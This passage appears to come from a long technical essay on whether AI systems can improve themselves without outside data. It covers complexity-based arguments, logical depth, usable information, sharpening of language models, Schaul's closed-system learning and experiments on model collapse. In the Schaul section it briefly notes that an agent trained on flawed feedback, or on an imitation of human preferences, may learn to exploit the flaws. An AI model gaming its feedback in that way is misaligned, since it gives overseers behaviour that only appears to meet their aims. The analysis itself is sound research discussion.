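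In a commenter's example, one program predicts the path of a ball thrown on the Moon by storing a hundred measured points and drawing straight lines between them. Another stores the ball's starting position, its starting velocity and the strength of the Moon's gravity, and calculates the curve. The second program is shorter and makes better predictions, so if the first worked out the curve from its hundred points and wrote the second, it would have written a better program than itself.

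A version of the third step holds when the first program is the shortest one that reaches a given accuracy. Any more accurate program also reaches that accuracy, so it can't be shorter. Troynikov's defence of the step seems to assume, without saying so, that the first program is the shortest. A program that people wrote or that training produced is very unlikely to be the shortest. It will contain redundant code and errors, and a successor can improve by removing them.

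Troynikov could also appeal to a theorem by Shane Legg. In *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) proved that some programs can learn to predict every sequence up to a high level of complexity, but that any such program must itself be highly complex. A closed system therefore can't turn itself into a predictor for all sequences up to a complexity much greater than its own. But these include huge numbers of sequences that follow rules too long and arbitrary for anyone to care about, and a program could fail on most of them while getting much better at physics or chess.

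### Yudkowsky's simulated universe

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had disputed the link between complexity and ability years earlier in *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008). It describes a hypothetical program that simulates an entire universe from its laws of physics. If the program is 500 bits long, the Kolmogorov complexity of the whole universe, including all its species, machines and libraries, is by definition at most about 500 bits. A single planet in it would be far more complex than the whole, because you would have to specify which planet you meant as well as the laws.

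He applies the same reasoning to evolution. Suppose a program simulates 10⁴⁴ competing organisms, one estimate of the number that have ever lived on Earth, and prints the winner. The rules of the tournament determine the winner, so its complexity is no greater than theirs, however intricate it is. Making a few million random changes to the organisms during the simulation would greatly increase the winner's complexity, but nobody would expect it to make the winner better.

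Some skeptics of self-improvement cite the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever. No program can do this for all programs, and a program that does it correctly for all programs up to a certain size must itself be at least about that size. The skeptics conclude that a system has to take in complexity from outside to solve more of these problems, so a closed system can't improve.

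Yudkowsky calls this a non sequitur, and he is right. The theorem shows that complexity is necessary for solving more cases, but not that it is sufficient. Adding "a bucket of random bits" to a program makes it more complex without helping it solve anything new. He also doubts that most programs come close to their limit, and writes that he would be astonished if a 500-state machine solved the halting problem for all machines with up to 50 states.

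Yudkowsky argues that observation would add little to the mathematics of a closed system with unlimited memory. The system could write out every experience it might have within some number of steps, along with its reaction to each, and these would include any proof it might have read in the sky. The exception would be a light in the sky that happened to flash the right answers to halting problems. The system would have to trust the light without any reason to, because checking the answers would take an ability it lacked.

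Yudkowsky concedes a limit involving the Busy Beaver numbers. In one common definition, Busy Beaver(100) is the longest that a 100-state machine can run and still eventually stop. Anyone who knew this number could solve the halting problem for every 100-state machine by running it for that long and checking whether it was still going. Yudkowsky expects that a machine with fewer than 100 states could unfold into a civilisation as powerful as anything our own will become. A mind without sensory input should therefore be unable to work out Busy Beaver(100). This limit does little to weaken the worry that AI systems will outgrow people, since he guesses that humanity's descendants will never work out the numbers beyond about Busy Beaver(20) either.

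His examples depend on unlimited memory and time, so they show only that the ceiling on a closed system is extremely high. He concedes that a mind running on a laptop might be much more limited in practice.

### AlphaZero after one game and after 10²⁰

Finite computers show the same gap between complexity and skill. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess and Go by playing against itself. A version that has played one game and a version that has played 10²⁰ have the same source code, apart from the few characters that set the number of games. The second version's trained network has millions of adjusted weights and looks much more complicated, but the code, the number of games and the starting value for the random number generator determine every weight. So the two versions have almost the same Kolmogorov complexity, although the second is far better at Go.

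The two versions differ mostly in running time, which Kolmogorov complexity does not measure. The second version can already play strongly, while the first would have to keep running to reach that skill. The argument that the first version already had the second's skill, because it would have become the second if left running, repeats Yampolskiy's proof and leaves out the same difference. McCabe made a similar point about hardware in 2008. A billion personal computers probably have a complexity within a few orders of magnitude of one computer's, but their capabilities differ by much more.

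### What a successor cannot contain

The complexity argument does hold for facts that only observation can settle. Suppose someone flips a coin 20 times out of sight, which allows 1,048,576 possible patterns. If a program gave each successor a different pattern, one of the first 1,048,576 successors would contain the right one, but nothing inside the program would show which. Picking it out takes 20 bits, about as many as a million generations add in Mahoney's bound. In both cases the 20 bits are a serial number, like the model number on de Blanc's machine, and are not evidence of how the coin landed.

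Mahoney, in *What would be the simplest system capable of recursive self improvement*, guessed that the smallest such system would need the complexity of its hardware or programming language, plus that of a model of its environment, which is unknown. The limit matters most for the environment model, because most of that model can come only from observation. McCabe thought that this made the whole issue moot, since any device in the real world takes in a huge amount of complex input. Each bit of input can raise the limit by up to one bit, so a gigabyte of unpredictable sensor readings raises it by as much as eight billion bits, while a million generations of rewriting raise it by about 20.

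## What computation can draw out of a fixed input

For many questions, the input already settles the answer, and the difficulty is working it out. Others, such as how a hidden coin landed, can only be answered by observation. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives an example of the first kind, using the largest prime known at the time, 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. A short program would be certain to find the next prime, and mathematicians can say in advance how many steps it would need at most. Yet nobody would have claimed to know that next prime. The paper's explanation is that there is a fast method for writing out the digits of the known prime, but no known method that is both fast and certain to find the next one.

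The main theoretical reply to the objection rests on answers of this kind, which a system can reach by working longer on the same input. Several theories are meant to measure what the extra work gains. They differ in their assumptions about what the system has at the start and in the limit they place on the gains.

### How a deduction can be informative

The same problem arises in logic. *The enduring scandal of deduction* (D'Agostino and Floridi, 2009) starts from a standard definition under which the information in a statement, measured in bits, is −log₂ of its probability, so less probable statements carry more. "The card is a heart" has a probability of one quarter and carries 2 bits, while a statement that is true whatever happens has a probability of 1 and carries none. A conclusion Q follows from a premise P exactly when "if P, then Q" is true whatever happens. By this definition,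 then, the step from premises to conclusion never adds information, and a theorem of geometry contains nothing beyond the axioms. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this the "scandal of deduction" because it seems to leave mathematics without a purpose.

Carl Hempel, another philosopher, had accepted the conclusion in 1945. He held that a theorem may be psychologically new, because we hadn't noticed that our axioms implied it, but that it asserts nothing new. This is consistent, but it doesn't support the argument against self-improvement. A system that can prove a theorem it couldn't prove before has got better at mathematics, even if its axioms already implied the theorem.

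Hintikka wanted to measure the progress that inference makes. In *Complexity of information extraction in logical semantics*, Hintikka explains that some of the possibilities a statement seems to leave open are only apparent, and that it takes inference to rule them out. Surface information is calculated with these possibilities still counted as open, and depth information with them excluded. For example, the clues of a proper Sudoku allow exactly one finished grid, so the depth information is complete before you start. But an empty cell may at first seem to allow four or five digits. Each digit you eliminate raises the surface information, which equals the depth information once the puzzle is solved.

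Hintikka's formal theory gives the wrong result for Sudoku. It covers only deductions in a logic that can express statements about every object and the relations between objects. For statements built from "and", "or", "not" and "if", surface and depth information are the same, because a mechanical test can always decide whether a conclusion follows. The rules and clues of a Sudoku can be written in that simpler language, so by his measure solving one gives no new information.

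D'Agostino and Floridi reply that a mechanical test can exist but be too slow to use. The textbook test is a truth table, which has one row for each way the basic statements can be true or false. For 300 basic statements it has 2³⁰⁰ rows, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Better tests exist, but nobody has found one that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

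Their own measure depends on how much a reasoner has to suppose along the way. For example, the premises might be that a burglar came in by the door or the window, that the dog barks if anyone uses the door, and that it barks if anyone uses the window. To conclude that the dog barked, you suppose that the burglar used the door, then that he used the window, and find that the dog barked either way. The premises contain neither supposition. D'Agostino and Floridi call such temporary assumptions virtual information. Harder problems require suppositions inside other suppositions, and the work can multiply with each level. Limiting the number of levels gives a logic that a computer can handle in reasonable time. Raising the limit step by step approaches the whole of this simpler logic but takes more and more computation. On their account, a deduction is uninformative only if it needs no suppositions.

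A reasoner of this kind starts with its premises and the rules of logic, and it can derive at most what the premises imply. The axioms of arithmetic, for example, imply infinitely many theorems.

### Accessible information

Zenil and colleagues put the same idea into the language of information theory. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, they consider a learner that wants to know about some unknown mechanism M and has observations D and background knowledge B. It can afford only a limited amount of computation, b. The accessible information is the most that any affordable procedure can extract:

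I_b^acc(M; D, B) = max I(M; A(D, B)), over all procedures A that fit within the budget b

Accessible information is, strictly speaking, a supremum, which procedures within the budget may approach without reaching. It never falls as the budget grows, because a procedure that fits a small budget also fits a larger one. By the data-processing inequality, it can never exceed I(M; D, B), the total information the evidence carries about M.

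Their example is a search along a row of positions, one of which has a mark. If there are 1,024 positions and the mark is equally likely to be in any of them, its location is worth log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, and the row as a whole carries all 10. Now let someone inspect only 512 positions. Half the time they find the mark and have learned 10 bits. The other half of the time they find nothing, but they have cut the possibilities from 1,024 to 512, which is worth 1 bit. On average they learn (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5 bits. For n positions, of which they inspect b, the general formula is:

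log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) × log₂(n − b)

The row contains 10 bits throughout, but inspecting 256 positions gives about 2.8 of them and inspecting 768 gives 8. After 1,023 inspections the location is certain, because only one position is left.

Each inspection in the example could fairly be counted as a new observation, which would mean the learner hadn't received its whole input yet. Factoring doesn't have this problem, because anyone who looks at the number 8,051 has the whole input. If they divide it by each prime in turn, they reach the smaller factor, 83, on the twenty-third division. After only ten divisions, they would know just that the smaller factor is greater than 29. For the product of two 100-digit primes, the same method would take more than 10⁹⁶ divisions.

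The definition covers what the best procedure could achieve within a given limit on computation, but not how a learner would find that procedure. It breaks down for a single fixed number, since a program that prints "83" needs no divisions. It works only because M varies, so the same procedure has to handle many different numbers. A learner can therefore improve by using more computation or by finding a better procedure that uses the same amount. The second is more interesting for recursive self-improvement, because a faster method of factoring would help with every later number.

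Zenil and colleagues argue that the evidence sets the limit through what it determines, and that only new evidence can raise that limit. They also reject an argument that would make all computation seem pointless. A single short program can describe an endless series of ever larger searches, and the limit on information applies to the whole series, but a result is not available until somebody runs the search that finds it.

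### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put the limit in a different place, on the reader who has to make predictions. The reader may use only the predictors in some set V, such as all the programs that run quickly. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in V can achieve when it sees X and has to assign a probability to the true value of Y. The penalty is −log₂ of that probability. H_V(Y|∅) is the lowest penalty without seeing X. The usable information in X about Y is the difference:

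I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

Xu and colleagues illustrate usable information with an encrypted message that is equally likely to be "attack" or "retreat". The reader understands plain English but cannot break codes. Before the reader sees any text, the best prediction gives each word a probability of one half, for a penalty of 1 bit. The encrypted text doesn't improve that prediction, so the penalty stays at 1 bit and the usable information is zero. After decryption the reader can predict with certainty, so the penalty falls to zero and the usable information is 1 bit. Decryption has increased the usable information, although processing can never increase Shannon's measure. If V contains every possible predictor, the two measures are identical.

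In the example of the shop owner's mood, the processing brought in a fact from outside. Decryption need not do so, because the public key and unlimited computation are enough to recover the message. (Someone who uses the secret key does bring in a fact from outside.)

Usable information can also be much greater in one direction than in the other, whereas Shannon's mutual information is the same in both. A fast program can compute the product of two large primes, but as far as anyone knows, it can infer almost nothing about the primes from the product.

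Something stronger than the reader has to do the processing. If a predictor in V could decrypt the message, the encrypted text would have been usable without processing. In an AI system, the extra strength can come from having more time. A system that must answer within a second is the limited reader, but the same system can spend a month beforehand working through its data and storing the results in a form it can use quickly. Still, no processing lets a limited reader predict better than an unlimited reader of the original text.

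### Logical depth

None of these measures reflects how much work went into an object. In *Complexity in the Universe*, the physicist Charles Bennett proposes one that does, called logical depth. An object is deep if it contains evidence of a long computation, just as a fossil is plausible only as the result of long evolution.

In his later post *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), Bennett calls an object d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps could be shortened by at least s bits. A string of coin flips is shallow because the fastest program that prints it contains a copy of it and can't be shortened. A string of zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. The second million digits of pi look as random as coin flips, and a fast program that contained a copy of them would be over three million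 bits long. But a short program can slowly calculate them from the definition of pi, which makes the long program an implausible explanation of the digits. Bennett says only that these digits may be deep, because nobody has proved that a short program can't calculate them quickly.

Depth obeys what he calls a slow growth law. A fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. Depth distinguishes the two versions of AlphaZero, even though Kolmogorov complexity does not. Unless there is a much faster way to compute it, the network that has played 10²⁰ games is much deeper than the one that has played a single game.

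Copying a deep object takes little computation, however. In Bennett's example, one bacterium dropped into a flask of sterile nutrient adds a great deal of organised complexity, and the billions that grow from it add hardly any more. By the same reasoning, a system that begins with human text gets the results of centuries of work without repeating that work, which is a good reason to count the text as a large input.

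Depth measures the work needed to produce an object, not its usefulness. The digits of pi may be deep, but storing more of them would not make a system more capable in any useful sense. Bennett's notion of a "wise" object is closer to what self-improvement requires. A wise object is deep and also makes a large and interesting family of other deep objects quick to produce. His standard example is a table of answers to a hard class of problems. A good collection of lemmas would be another, since it shortens many later proofs. Only the available computation limits depth, but the definition of a wise object gives no method for finding one.

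### Sharpening

Language models are often better at judging an answer than at producing one. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) use this gap to explain how a model could improve by training on its own answers. They accept that the model can't create information it lacks, and they attribute the gain entirely to computation.

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This is easy to calculate for any given answer, but finding the most probable answer can be extremely hard. Picking the most probable token at each step can miss it. Suppose an answer can begin with "Since", at 60%, or "Let", at 40%. "Since" leads to ten equally likely continuations, so each of those answers has a probability of 6%. "Let" leads to a single continuation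 90% of the time, so that answer has a probability of 36%. A model that picks the most probable token each time begins with "Since" and ends up with one of the 6% answers.

The remedy is to draw several complete answers, keep the one the model gives the highest probability, and train the model on it. In the example, ten draws would include the 36% answer about 99 times in 100. After this training, which Huang and colleagues call sharpening, the model gives the answer straight away. They prove that once an answer has more than half the total probability, picking the most likely token each time always produces it.

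All this depends on the good answer turning up among the draws. Huang and colleagues express the condition as a coverage coefficient:

C_cov = average over questions x of 1 / π(y*(x) | x)

Here y*(x) is the model's most probable answer to question x, and π(y*(x) | x) is the probability that the untrained model gives it. The fraction is the average number of draws needed to get that answer. If the answer appears one time in two for half of the questions and one time in 1,000 for the rest, the coefficient is (2 + 1,000)/2 = 501, and nearly all of it comes from the hard questions. With 50 draws, the model would almost certainly produce its most probable answer to an easy question, but would do so for a hard one only about 5% of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only draws answers and looks up their probabilities needs a number of draws proportional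 to this coefficient. For long answers the coefficient can be extremely large.

A reinforcement learning method that deliberately tries unusual answers can partly get round the need for good coverage, if it can look up the probability of any answer it chooses and the model has a simple enough mathematical structure. In one idealised family of models, this reduces the work needed to reach the target from an exponential amount to a manageable one, but the target is still the model's own most probable answer.

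That answer also has to be a good one, and the evidence on this is mixed. When Huang and colleagues drew 50 answers per question, nearly all the models they tried produced at least one correct answer to most questions. Choosing the most probable answer usually gave better results than picking the most likely token at each step, and most of the benefit came from the first 10 or 20 draws. But sometimes more draws made the results worse. With gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older OpenAI model, the procedure favoured short answers to school mathematics questions because they have higher probabilities, but short answers left out the working that the model needed. With a weak model, probability was a poor guide to correctness. A better selection method could have found correct answers among the draws that this one missed.

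The theory assumes that the base model already has the knowledge and that its own ratings are a reasonable guide to quality. At best, sharpening makes the model reliably give the answer that the base model rates highest, whether or not that answer is right. Once the model gives that answer 99% of the time, a second round of sharpening on the same questions would achieve very little, because the model would still rate the same answer highest.

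More recent work on self-training reports a similar limit. In *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), small models improve by training on problems they generate from short topic descriptions, but the method "can only amplify existing knowledge", and a model's consistent errors still enter the training. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that a base model already has strong reasoning ability, which remarkably few examples can bring out. It concludes that pre-training is the bottleneck, because later training mostly reveals abilities the model already has.

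Sharpening could still lead to further gains on harder questions, though the theory does not address this. If a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right 60% of the time, and its errors are independent, it solves the whole problem about once in 165 attempts. If sharpening on short problems raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it solves the ten-step problem about 60% of the time. Correct answers that were rare now appear often enough to train on. This works only if the correct step was already the model's most likely choice and the skill carries over to longer problems. Experiments would need to test both conditions.

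### Schaul's three conditions

Sharpening evaluates outputs using the model's own probabilities, which limit how much the model can improve. Schaul's *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* arrives at a much higher limit by leaving the method of evaluation open. It describes an agent inside a closed system and an observer outside who measures the agent's performance. The observer's assessments can't reach the agent, so it has to learn from a substitute that the designers build in at the start. Schaul claims that such an agent can master "any desired capability" if it meets three conditions, which concern feedback, coverage and scale.

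Feedback has to stay in line with what the observer wants for as long as the process runs. Reinforcement learning can correct bad behaviour if the feedback is good, but nothing in a closed system corrects the feedback itself. If the feedback is flawed, an agent that trains for long enough is likely to learn to exploit the flaw.

Coverage means that the agent must keep trying a wide enough range of things, including the ones the observer cares about. Good feedback does not guarantee this, and a judge that always prefers the better of two answers is no help if the agent never produces the better one. This requirement is broader than coverage in Huang's theory, which concerns only the answers the model scores highest, but the reason for it is the same.

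The scale condition requires enough computing power and memory. Schaul treats any shortage as temporary, partly because simple learning methods have often succeeded once researchers gave them far more experience and computation.

In his imagined system for proving the Riemann hypothesis, the observer asks only whether the system has found a proof. The program never receives the answer and learns only from points, which it earns for valid proofs whether or not they bring the Riemann hypothesis any closer. Progress therefore depends heavily on coverage, and the program has to break theorems into parts and formulate reusable lemmas. Otherwise, it might keep finding new proofs of easy theorems indefinitely without getting closer to its goal.

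Schaul gave reasons to doubt that the feedback available in 2024 would be good enough for language in general. Predicting the next piece of text gives a dependable score, but it matches poorly with what people want from a model and can't guide the model beyond its training text. Human preferences match what people want by definition, but a closed system can't ask for new ones. Developers can build in a separate model trained to imitate those preferences, but the agent may learn to exploit the imitation's mistakes, and the imitation is least reliable on unfamiliar material, which an improving agent eventually reaches.

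If all the conditions hold, Schaul writes, only resources limit the improvement. He also argues that when a system can rewrite itself, the parts that never change cap its performance. Making one of those parts adjustable can't lower the cap, because the agent could always restore the original. This is correct about the best possible performance, but an agent that can alter more of itself can also do itself more damage, and Schaul acknowledges that the learning process might keep the agent from reaching that best.

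The argument depends mostly on the feedback condition, and what that condition requires varies by subject. In mathematics, a proof checker can provide the feedback with only a set of axioms and rules, which already determine which proofs are valid. The limit is what the axioms imply, which is far more than anyone has proved. Judging whether a new drug will damage the liver would require facts about the liver that nobody has yet measured, so the designers couldn't build in a checker for this. Schaul asks what a circle of philosophers would know by now if they had begun with Socrates and kept talking undisturbed for thousands of years. They might have worked out a great deal of number theory, but they would not have discovered Neptune.

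## Experiments with models trained on their own unselected output

Schaul's closed system needs good feedback, but researchers have also run loops without any. In these loops, a model generates data and the next model learns to imitate all of it. Many of these models got worse from one generation to the next, and critics of self-improvement such as Pickering cite this as evidence against it.

### Copying a copy

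A generative model assigns a probability to every possible output. Training adjusts those probabilities to match whatever produced the training data. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q), which is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. In these terms, Zenil and colleagues' point that the best imitator of a model Qₜ is a copy of it becomes:

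Qₜ₊₁ = the Q that minimises D(Qₜ‖Q) = Qₜ

Variety is lost because a finite sample of outputs represents the old model imperfectly. Suppose the successor is trained on N outputs and reproduces their frequencies exactly. Variety can be measured as the chance that two random outputs differ. Two outputs from the successor have a 1/N chance of tracing back to the same training example, in which case they are identical. Otherwise they trace back to separate examples, which differ as often as any two outputs of the old model. On average, then, each generation loses a fraction 1/N of the variety. After 1,000 generations, about 37% of the variety is left if N is 1,000 (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), while only about a millionth is lost if N is one billion.

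Rare outputs tend to disappear first. An output the model produces one time in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 examples, and a successor that only copies the frequencies in those examples can never produce it again. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) showed that when models are trained repeatedly on their own output, the time before a word disappears is roughly proportional to the number of times it occurred in the original text.

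### Church towers and jackrabbits

The best-known experiment appeared in *Nature* in July 2024, in the paper *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, which gave them an artificial dataset as large as the original. They fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, used that model to write another dataset, and continued for nine generations. They ran the whole experiment five times.

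The researchers measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among at each token, so lower is better. Before any fine-tuning, OPT-125m scored 115 on the Wikipedia text. In the loop that kept none of the original text, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. (Elsewhere the paper gives 34 as the average for the model fine-tuned on real text.) The later models were worse than the first at predicting Wikipedia, but still far better than OPT-125m before fine-tuning. When the researchers put a random 10% of the original text back into every generation, performance fell only slightly.

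The decline is more striking in the samples than in the scores. Given a passage about the building of medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled but relevant paragraph on church architecture. The fifth-generation model produced a long list of languages, and the ninth a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The later models mostly wrote text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but also some that it would never have produced. Penalising repetition did not help, and roughly doubled the perplexity.

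The models' use of beam search probably sped up the decline. Beam search, as used here, follows the five most probable continuations at each step and so favours the likeliest text. Sharpening, described by Huang and colleagues, also trains a model on its most probable outputs, and it can raise accuracy on questions that have one right answer. But an encyclopedia article can continue in many acceptable ways, so training on the most probable text reduces variety. The paper's conclusion is about "indiscriminate use of model-generated content", which is what the experiment tested.

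### Image generators that go MAD

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2023), Alemohammad and colleagues repeatedly trained image generators on their own output. MAD stands for model autophagy disorder. *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) explains the name as a reference to mad cow disease and describes the symptoms as a steady loss of quality and diversity.

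*Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) summarises an experiment that compared three designs. In the fully synthetic loop, each model trains only on generated images. In the synthetic augmentation loop, each model trains on the original photographs plus generated images. In the fresh data loop, which was the only one to avoid degradation, each generation's training data includes new real images.

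One of the augmentation runs used StyleGAN2, a program that generates photographs of faces. The researchers scored it by Fréchet Inception Distance, which uses an image-recognition network to measure how far generated images are from real ones. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) recount in *Position* that the distance doubled by the fifth generation and then stopped rising. A later paper, *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024), reports a training method that fully prevents the decline in quality in the augmentation loop, with no outside knowledge beyond the original images.

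### Keeping the old data

In many of the early experiments, researchers discarded each generation's training data before starting the next. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues instead trained each model on the original real data together with the synthetic data from every earlier generation. The collapse no longer occurred, either in language models or in image generators.

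In the thermometer example, a program stores the average of the 100 readings, which is typically off by a tenth of a degree, and prints 100 artificial readings scattered around it by about a degree. If the next program is given only those artificial readings, its average will typically differ from the first program's by another tenth, in a random direction. These random errors partly cancel, so the typical error grows with the square root of the number of programs. The tenth program is typically off by 0.3 degrees and the hundredth by one degree.

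Now let each program average everything so far, including the real readings. The second program's new batch makes up half of its data, so the error in that batch moves the average only half as far. The third program's new batch counts for a third, the fourth's for a quarter, and so on. Independent errors combine by adding their squares, so after very many programs the typical error is:

0.1 × √(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) = 0.1 × √(π²/6) ≈ 0.128 degrees

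However long the loop runs, the typical error never grows more than 28% above its starting value, even though the real readings become a vanishing share of the data. Dey and Donoho named this pattern the π²/6 pathway in 2024, and *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) credits them with proving that accumulating data works for exponential families, a large class of standard statistical models. It adds that the final model is still worse than one trained purely on real data. The same is true of the thermometer, where keeping the old data limits the error but never brings it below the original tenth of a degree.

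A loop that replaces its data each generation can also avoid collapse if each batch is sufficiently larger than the last. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) shows that the number of synthetic samples has to grow faster than linearly with the generation number. If successive thermometer programs learn from 100, 400, 900 and 1,600 readings, their errors form the same series as before and the total again levels off at 0.128. Extra computation can therefore replace stored data, but it only limits the loss of accuracy.

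### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions, some of which conflict. A few papers count any increase in error as collapse. Others require the error to grow without limit, the variety to shrink to nothing, rare cases to disappear, or the model to invent things the real data never contained. The thermometer programs that keep their old data have collapsed by the first definition, since their error of 0.128 is more than 0.1, but not by the second.

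The same ambiguity explains a dispute over the face generator. Alemohammad's group called the result collapse because a distance had doubled. Gerstgrasser's group took the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the distance had levelled off. Schaeffer and colleagues make a similar point about the 2023 preprint of Shumailov's study. In its language-model experiment, perplexity rose at first, then fell back and settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's, so the loss was lasting but the error did not grow without limit.

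In the simplest case, where each model copies the frequencies in its sample, Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the number of generations before only one output remains is proportional to the sample size multiplied by the entropy of the original data. Public text alone runs to about a quadrillion tokens, so taken at face value, the formula implies that people could train trillions of models before noticing total collapse. The researchers expect rare cases to disappear much sooner, which they consider a real threat, particularly to groups who seldom appear in the data. They do not expect the catastrophic failures that press reports predicted, because developers keep existing web data when they train new models. Their forecast covers pre-training on web data and provides little information about a system that deliberately trains on its own work.

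### A steady supply of real data

On the web, people keep writing while machine-written text piles up. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, analyse this case. In every round, a fixed share α of the new data is real and the rest comes from the current model, and all of it stays in the training set. They prove that the model still converges on the true source of the real data. After t rounds the error is at most proportional to:

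t^(−min(p, α))

Here p measures how fast the same method learns from real data alone. When p and α are equal, there is also a logarithmic factor. Many statistical methods have a p of about one half, so halving the error takes four times as much data. If more than half of each round's data is real, the loop learns at that normal rate. If only a tenth is real, halving the bound takes 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as many rounds. Simulations with known distributions, each run for 2,000 rounds, broadly matched the predicted rates.

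The theorem guarantees convergence on the source of the real data, so if that data always has the same bias, the loop converges on the biased version. If the data improves over time, early biases fade, but no faster than the data improves.

Wang, Niu and Li also fine-tuned a small language model for 50 rounds on Wikipedia text, using 1,024 blocks of 1,024 tokens each round. With no real text, the variety of its output fell almost to zero and its predictions steadily worsened. With 10% real text, variety held up and the model continued to improve on unseen articles. They do not report a comparison model trained on only the real 10%, so the improvement may have come entirely from the roughly 5,000 blocks of new Wikipedia text. The result shows that a model can still learn from real text when synthetic text is mixed in, but it does not show that the synthetic text helped. Similarly, in an experiment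 with handwritten digits, image quality improved steadily only when some of the images were real.

The convergence proof requires the loop to keep its old data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that loops that mix real and synthetic data collapse when the synthetic share exceeds a limit, which varies by task. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another, and finds that a model can train on only synthetic data without collapsing if that data comes from a stable source. The models at risk are those downstream of a model that has no stable source of its own.

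### One real data point

*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025; published in *Physical Review Letters* in 2026) examines how small the supply of outside data can be for exponential families. It first shows why a model trained only on its own output collapses. When the model estimates its settings by maximum likelihood, the standard method, its average stays the same in expectation from one generation to the next. But it can reach a few states that it can't leave. If a coin-flipping program is trained on 100 of its own flips and all of them are heads, it will set its chance of heads to 1, and no later program will print tails. A program that starts with a 0.6 chance of heads ends up printing only heads 60% of the time and only tails 40% of the time.

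Adding a single data point from outside in each round can prevent this, however many points the model generates. If each round has one real coin flip and a million artificial ones, sampling error moves the model's setting by about 0.0005 in a random direction, while the real flip moves it towards the truth by only about a millionth of the remaining gap. Over a million rounds, the random moves largely cancel and add up to about 0.5. The moves towards the truth tend to go in the same direction, so they add up to an effect of similar size.

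A loop can avoid collapse and still be very inaccurate. For a coin whose true chance of heads is 0.6, with one real flip per round, the paper's formula for long-run behaviour gives a program whose chance of heads wanders almost evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 real flips per round, it typically stays within about 0.035 of the truth. Averaging the real flips from 100 such rounds, without the program, would typically give an estimate within 0.005.

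An assumption can sometimes do the same job as a data point. If every program starts by assuming that the coin is probably close to fair, the loop can avoid both extremes without any facts about the coin, but it then hovers around that assumption rather than the truth. Jangjoo and colleagues also found that in a model used for counting events, such an assumption did not prevent collapse but outside data did. They conclude that the remedy depends on the details of the model. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) is less careful, stating that one data point prevents collapse "in all cases". It adds that the team saw similar behaviour in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network, and has yet to test larger ones.

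The outcome of a closed loop may also depend on how the learner is built. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* describes a mathematical model in which generations of learners, each trained on generated data, can settle on a structured dataset instead of degrading. The networks are much simpler than language models, so this is at most a hint that training on unselected output can produce something useful.

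### How Zenil's claim changed

The early version of Zenil's *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (2026), on which the Hackaday article relied, argued that a model must degenerate if the share of outside data in its training falls towards zero. None of these experiments supports a claim that strong, and the thermometer programs that keep their old readings are a counterexample, since their share of real data falls towards zero while their error stays below 0.13 degrees. Zenil and colleagues withdrew the claim in the later version. Their calculation with two shrinking weights for the outside data shows that whether a model degenerates depends on how fast the share falls.

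The calculation assumes that each model learns its training mixture exactly. Each round then multiplies the gap between the model and the outside data by 1 − αₜ, where αₜ is the outside share in round t, starting from t = 0. With the slower decline, αₜ = 1/(t+2), the gap after T rounds is:

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × T/(T+1) = 1/(T+1)

Each numerator cancels the denominator before it. With the faster decline, αₜ = 1/(t+2)², the product is (T+2)/(2(T+1)), which is 0.545 after ten rounds and approaches one half. The sum of the shares 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, whereas 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … approaches about 0.645.

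Part of the early warning still holds. Zenil had also argued that random errors would make the model drift, and neither calculation includes such errors. If every round adds a fresh error of the same typical size, as it would with a fixed number of training examples, the first schedule still removes the original gap, but the new errors accumulate without limit, at a little under 60% of the size they would reach with no outside data. Limiting them would require larger samples or stored data.

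In the early version, Zenil also argued that self-improving systems must end up in this position, because they are supposed to become more autonomous. But he counted the results of a simulator or verifier as outside signal, so a system can work without people and still fall outside his theorems. He accepted this but doubted that open-ended subjects have reliable verifiers.

### Loops without a judge

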